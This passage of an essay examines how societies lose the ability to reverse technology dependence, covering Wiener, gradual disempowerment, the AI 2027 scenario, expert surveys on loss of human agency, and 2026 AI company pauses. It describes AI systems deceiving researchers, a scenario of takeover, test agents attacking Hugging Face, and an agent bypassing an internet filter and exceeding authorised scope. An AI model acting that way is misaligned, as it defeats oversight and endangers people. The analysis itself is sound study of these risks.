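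| Those harmed can't order a change | Largely, since customers and taxpayers had no vote on it | No, since they could turn to parliament | Partly, since Britain needed foreign transmitters |
| Cost of going back | Billions of pounds | Low so far, for a limited return | Low for star navigation, high for a new ground network |

Missing equipment is the easiest sign to see, but a society can usually buy replacements if someone still knows how to build and run them. THORP also shows that people may not use the alternative even when it is still available.

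Lost skills are harder to notice. *False Frankensteins* (Sabl, 2001) points out that anyone can unplug a computer, but someone who sorts addresses by choosing a menu command knows less about sorting than the clerk who once did it by hand. The Navy could recover its skill because another institution had kept it for its own reasons. Few engineers can still read the Maeslant barrier's original specifications, and no other institution has a reason to preserve that knowledge.

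Systems that depend on one another seem to be the hardest to undo, because each gives people a reason to keep the others. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament (2023)* asks how a state could make giving up nuclear weapons permanent. It proposes dismantling the whole network of materials, skills and institutions behind the weapons and letting unwritten know-how fade. By the same reasoning, a society that wants to be able to return to an older technology would have to preserve the materials, skills, institutions and know-how behind it.

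Whether anyone acts on the other signs depends on who can order a change. Swedes who needed cash were a minority, but many others sympathised with them, and parliament could act alone. THORP's customers complained to BNFL for years about rising costs and late work, but their contracts obliged them to pay whatever the plant cost to run, plus a margin.

Three cases can't show how reliable these signs are, especially since in two of them someone judged a return worth attempting. The signs also don't show whether a return would be desirable. The equipment, skills and offices of the commercial telegraph have nearly all gone, and hardly anyone needs them back. An old technology's equipment, skills and offices matter when the new one could fail suddenly or turn out to be harmful, and people would then need something to fall back on.

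Watching for these signs eases Collingridge's dilemma a little. People may have to wait years to learn what harm a new technology does, but they can find out at any time how many shops still accept cash or how many officers can use a sextant. Sweden acted while nearly all its food shops still took cash, without knowing whether or when card payments would fail.

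## Scenarios and expert judgement on losing control for good

Britain could have closed its reprocessing plant and carried on with the rest of its economy, and Sweden could protect cash without giving up anything else. Some researchers fear a broader loss, in which a society hands over one task after another until people can no longer steer it, without anyone having decided to give up control. No society has gone through this, so the argument that it could happen rests on scenarios and on what specialists expect.

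### Wiener on speed

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication, gave an early warning in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). One of his examples was Samuel's checkers program, which had learned to beat its own programmer. Wiener granted that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build, but understanding takes time. The machine may finish its task long before anyone works out what it was doing, and human criticism would then come too late to matter.

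Wiener concluded that if people start a machine that acts too fast and too irrevocably for them to interfere, they "had better be quite sure" that they have given it the purpose they really want. He compared such machines to magic that grants wishes literally, as in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", where a father wishes for 200 pounds and receives it as compensation for his son's death. He feared that a military machine trained on war games might similarly win on points in a way that destroyed the nation.

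His remedy was for human understanding to keep pace with the machine's performance. He was mostly thinking of one machine and of people who choose when to start it. More recent writers ask what happens when thousands of organisations each hand over a little control.

### How people could lose control step by step

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if no machine ever rebels. They think markets, states and culture serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and they also influence them without trying, because the systems can't run without human workers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

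Companies pay people because they need workers, and they make what households want because households have money to spend. Earlier machines replaced people at some tasks but left them others. If AI became a better substitute for people at nearly all tasks, households would earn a shrinking share of national income, and companies would have less reason to cater to them. A growing share of business could consist of automated companies supplying one another.

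For most of history, ideas could spread only if people repeated them, which gave some protection against ideas that harmed the people who held them. AI systems can now write, select and recommend what people read, and act as their companions. Kulveit and colleagues fear that ideas could spread because machines pass them on, whether or not those ideas are good for people.

Governments need taxpayers, officials, police and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate, as when soldiers won't fire on a crowd. If automated companies supplied the revenue and machines did the work of officials, police and soldiers, a government could ignore its citizens at much less risk. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), compare this with states that depend on oil revenue, whose rulers often invest little in their people because they don't rely on them for income. Norway has avoided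 this, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil.

People ordinarily use one of three systems, the economy, culture or the state, to correct another, as when voters make the state regulate companies. Kulveit and colleagues worry that all three could weaken as checks at the same time. Companies that earn more from AI can spend more on lobbying for looser rules, which let them automate faster. People who get their news and advice from those companies' systems may see nothing wrong with this. A government that held back on AI would risk falling behind its rivals.

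People can lose control for good without anyone intending it. Suppose a general strike can stop a country's economy as long as at least 30 of its 100 largest employers depend on people. Employers automate one by one to cut costs. When the 71st does so, workers lose the power to stop the economy, although that employer was deciding only about its own payroll.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, and limiting AI's influence through taxes and through rules that reserve some decisions for humans. They admit that nobody has a convincing plan for preventing the whole process.

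### Losing control before anyone notices

In the strike example, workers would discover their loss only when they next called a strike, perhaps ten years later. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, argued more generally in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020) that people who want to prevent a takeover should care most about the day they lose the ability to do much about it. That day may come years before the takeover, and before AI has visibly transformed the economy.

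*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, illustrates the gap between losing control and noticing the loss. Researchers at a leading AI company find signs that their best system is deceiving them, and a small committee has to choose whether to keep using it. In one of the two endings, the committee continues because it fears that China will catch up. The AI seems helpful for years and people grow richer, until it kills nearly everyone in 2030. The committee's decision is the last real chance to prevent this.

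In this scenario, unlike in gradual disempowerment, a few people make a fateful decision. But in both accounts people can live comfortably for years after losing control, so comfort is poor evidence that they still have it. They can learn more by using their powers from time to time, as Rijkswaterstaat does when it closes the Maeslant barrier every year.

If, as Kokotajlo argues, control can disappear before any visible harm, then years without harm are not evidence against the claim that it has already gone. Such a claim deserves attention only if it comes with something people can check now, such as whether the old equipment and skills still exist.

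### Objections and replies

Some economists doubt that people would lose their place in the economy. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics writer Noah Smith argues from comparative advantage that people could keep well-paid work even if machines were better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can make 100 diagnoses or write 50 letters, and a person can make 2 diagnoses or write 10 letters. Each letter takes the machine as long as two diagnoses, so it makes sense for people to write the letters. A person who writes for an hour saves 12 minutes of machine time. That hour of work is worth up to 40 pounds if machines are scarce and cost 200 pounds an hour, but at most 1 pound if they cost 5 pounds an hour.

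Comparative advantage gives people work to do, but their wages and bargaining power depend on machines staying scarce. Smith expects limits on computing power to keep machines scarce enough. The companies building data centres are trying to remove those limits, and nobody knows how far they will succeed.

People can also have power without working. Pensioners don't work, yet governments seek their support because they vote. Citizens could likewise live on shares in automated companies, or on taxes on them, and keep control through elections. But elections matter because officials, police and soldiers carry out the result, and Kulveit and colleagues describe a state that no longer needs those people. This objection is strongest for a society that automates its factories but keeps humans in its courts, army and election offices.

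AI might also help people resist losing control. A loyal adviser could warn each citizen that her influence was shrinking and help her organise with others. Kulveit and colleagues reply that making each system faithful to its owner isn't enough, because a company's faithful system will pursue the company's interests. Warnings alone may not be enough either, since the 71st employer may know what its choice does to the workers and make it anyway. Advisers would help more if they made it easier for employers or governments to reach agreements that bind everyone, which is possible but untested.

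In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades because organisations change slowly. They also expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI. Slow change would give people time to respond, but it doesn't refute the argument that they could lose control gradually. The jobs controlling AI are a better answer to that argument, if the people in them really do control it. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a falling share of the code as output grew, so such jobs may need protection from the pressure to produce more.

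### What 272 specialists expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares the loss of human agency with other dangers from AI. The study consulted 272 specialists in 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. 214 people completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

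The experts considered 24 risks, including the loss of human agency. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, defines this risk as people delegating key decisions to AI, or AI making decisions that reduce human control. This could leave people disempowered, less able to shape a fulfilling life, or mentally weaker.

For each risk they knew about, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the years 2025 to 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or a worldwide collapse of democracy. They did this twice, once assuming no new precautions and once assuming pragmatic, cost-effective ones. Each expert could also pick the three risks that concerned them most. These are the top five on each measure.

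| Highest expected severity without new precautions (out of 5) | Most often among an expert's three main concerns |
|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities (3.49) | Weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 per cent) |
| Competitive dynamics (3.49) | Power centralisation (23.5 per cent) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks (3.49) | Disinformation and influence (22.1 per cent) |
| Power centralisation (3.47) | Loss of a shared reality (21.6 per cent) |
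| False information (3.44) | Dangerous capabilities (21.6 per cent) |

Neither list includes loss of human agency, but the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with precautions.

Of the 272 experts, 127 claimed expertise in this risk, more than for most of the others, so a shortage of specialists doesn't explain its low placing. The scale may have lowered it. MIT FutureTech lists ten kinds of harm that experts considered, including deaths, financial loss, and damage to rights, democracy and privacy. A country where software quietly took over policy, while nobody died or lost money, might not score high on any of them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to picture extreme harm from attacks than from gradual social change, and five years is a short time for a gradual process. The process that Kulveit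 and colleagues describe also spans several of the 24 categories, so an expert who feared it may have chosen power centralisation instead.

In the written comments, one expert picked the loss of agency as a main concern because people would neglect it, even though the best chance of avoiding the worst outcomes might fall within those five years. After that, this expert feared, people might depend too heavily on millions of interacting AI agents to turn them off. Another put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent without new precautions and 5 per cent with them, because cheap measures seldom address gradual disempowerment. This expert held users primarily responsible for the risk, while a third blamed the developers of general-purpose AI, because they make their design decisions before anyone else has a choice to make.

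In Elon University (2026), experts who wrote about human resilience to AI gave a different ranking, with the loss of human agency as their greatest worry. Part of the difference may come from the question, since a person asked about resilience is likely to think of what people could lose in themselves. The format may also matter, because an essay has no scale of deaths and dollars.

These opinions can't establish how likely a permanent loss of control is. The Delphi researchers invited 826 people, directly or through colleagues, and 163 completed the survey. Those who care most about AI risk may have been more willing to take part. Saeri and colleagues also note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than generalist forecasters with good track records do. Crime statistics can partly anchor an estimate of AI-enabled fraud, but there is no record of societies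 that lost control to machines.

A scenario doesn't provide a probability either. The argument of Kulveit and colleagues requires roughly four things to happen: AI replaces most human labour, institutions drift away from people's interests, these effects reinforce one another, and nobody reverses them in time. If each step has an 80 per cent chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance of all four is 41 per cent. At 60 per cent each, it is 13 per cent. Existing evidence can't settle which figure is closer. The four steps are more useful as a list of things to watch, beginning with the share of national income that people earn by working.

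### What large companies disclose

Companies make many of the handovers that the argument depends on. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined which of the same 24 risks companies publicly acknowledge. The sample was the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and 100 drawn at random from the next 900. A language model searched 539 documents, mostly from 2024 to early 2026, for passages that acknowledged a risk, and people checked the result for each company.

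| Risk acknowledged | 100 largest companies | 1,000 largest (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 41 per cent | 18.5 per cent |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35 per cent | 16.1 per cent |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 6 per cent | 1.5 per cent |
| Loss of human agency | 4 per cent | 0.4 per cent |
| Power centralisation | 0 per cent | 0 per cent |
| None of the 24 | 32 per cent | 62 per cent |

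The estimate of 0.4 per cent means that none of the 100 companies drawn at random mentioned the loss of human agency. With a sample of that size, the true figure could be as high as about 3 per cent. The four companies that did mention it were all in the information sector, which includes software, media and telecommunications. The Delphi experts had rated the responsibility of companies that deploy AI for addressing this risk at 4.2 out of 5, and nearly all of the 100 largest companies deploy AI.

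A company may manage a risk without publishing anything about it, or mention a risk and do nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from the sample because their shares weren't publicly traded. Saeri and colleagues note that companies tend to report what threatens their own finances and omit harms to others. That fits the table, because a company that replaces its managers with software suffers little of the harm if the public's influence declines, and may even count the change as a success.

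Large companies are adopting AI quickly. According to US Census Bureau figures that Saeri and colleagues cite, the share of companies with at least 250 employees that use AI rose from 33 per cent in January 2026 to 42 per cent in August. Among all US businesses it was 22 per cent. Using AI is far from depending on it, but the companies adopting it fastest are also the ones whose choices affect the most people.

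### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 two leading AI companies stopped some of their own work, which gives some evidence about whether stopping is still possible. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents whose hacking skills OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 joined the attack. OpenAI took more than a week to understand what had happened, much as Wiener had feared.

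The companies then halted several kinds of work.

| Company | What it halted | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, as it announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August, when it restarted the run |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, according to a post of 31 August |
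| Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests with outside partners | It announced the halt in the same post |
| OpenAI | All other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | From late September, until it is confident in additional safeguards |
| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | It shelved the release, according to press reports of 28 September |

The August dates come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic described its measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

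OpenAI resumed quickly after the August pauses. On 1 September it classed GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, as its first to reach the "critical" level of hacking ability, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. On 20 September, two months after the Hugging Face incident, an agent in a training run was still able to get past a filter on its internet access and put a question to an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) gives this as the reason for the September pause. AP linked the pause instead to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer.

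The companies made all of these decisions themselves and can resume at will. None of the pauses was conditional on scientific consensus or public support, the two conditions in the Statement on Superintelligence. President Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". In February 2026 Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

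Competitors kept working while OpenAI stopped. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had used *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to call for the industry to coordinate its pace, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court.

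The pauses show that a company can still interrupt the training of a new model, at least for weeks. Training is probably the easiest thing to stop, because no customer depends on an unreleased model. The August measures delayed future systems and didn't require any hospital or ministry to give up one it already used. OpenAI's September statement, read literally, also covered tool use by its most capable models, though the press described it as a pause in training.

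Withdrawing a system that people rely on would be a harder test, because its users would lose out as well as its maker. A ministry could try this on a small scale by switching off its AI agents for a day, after giving notice and exempting emergency services, and recording which tasks its staff could no longer do.
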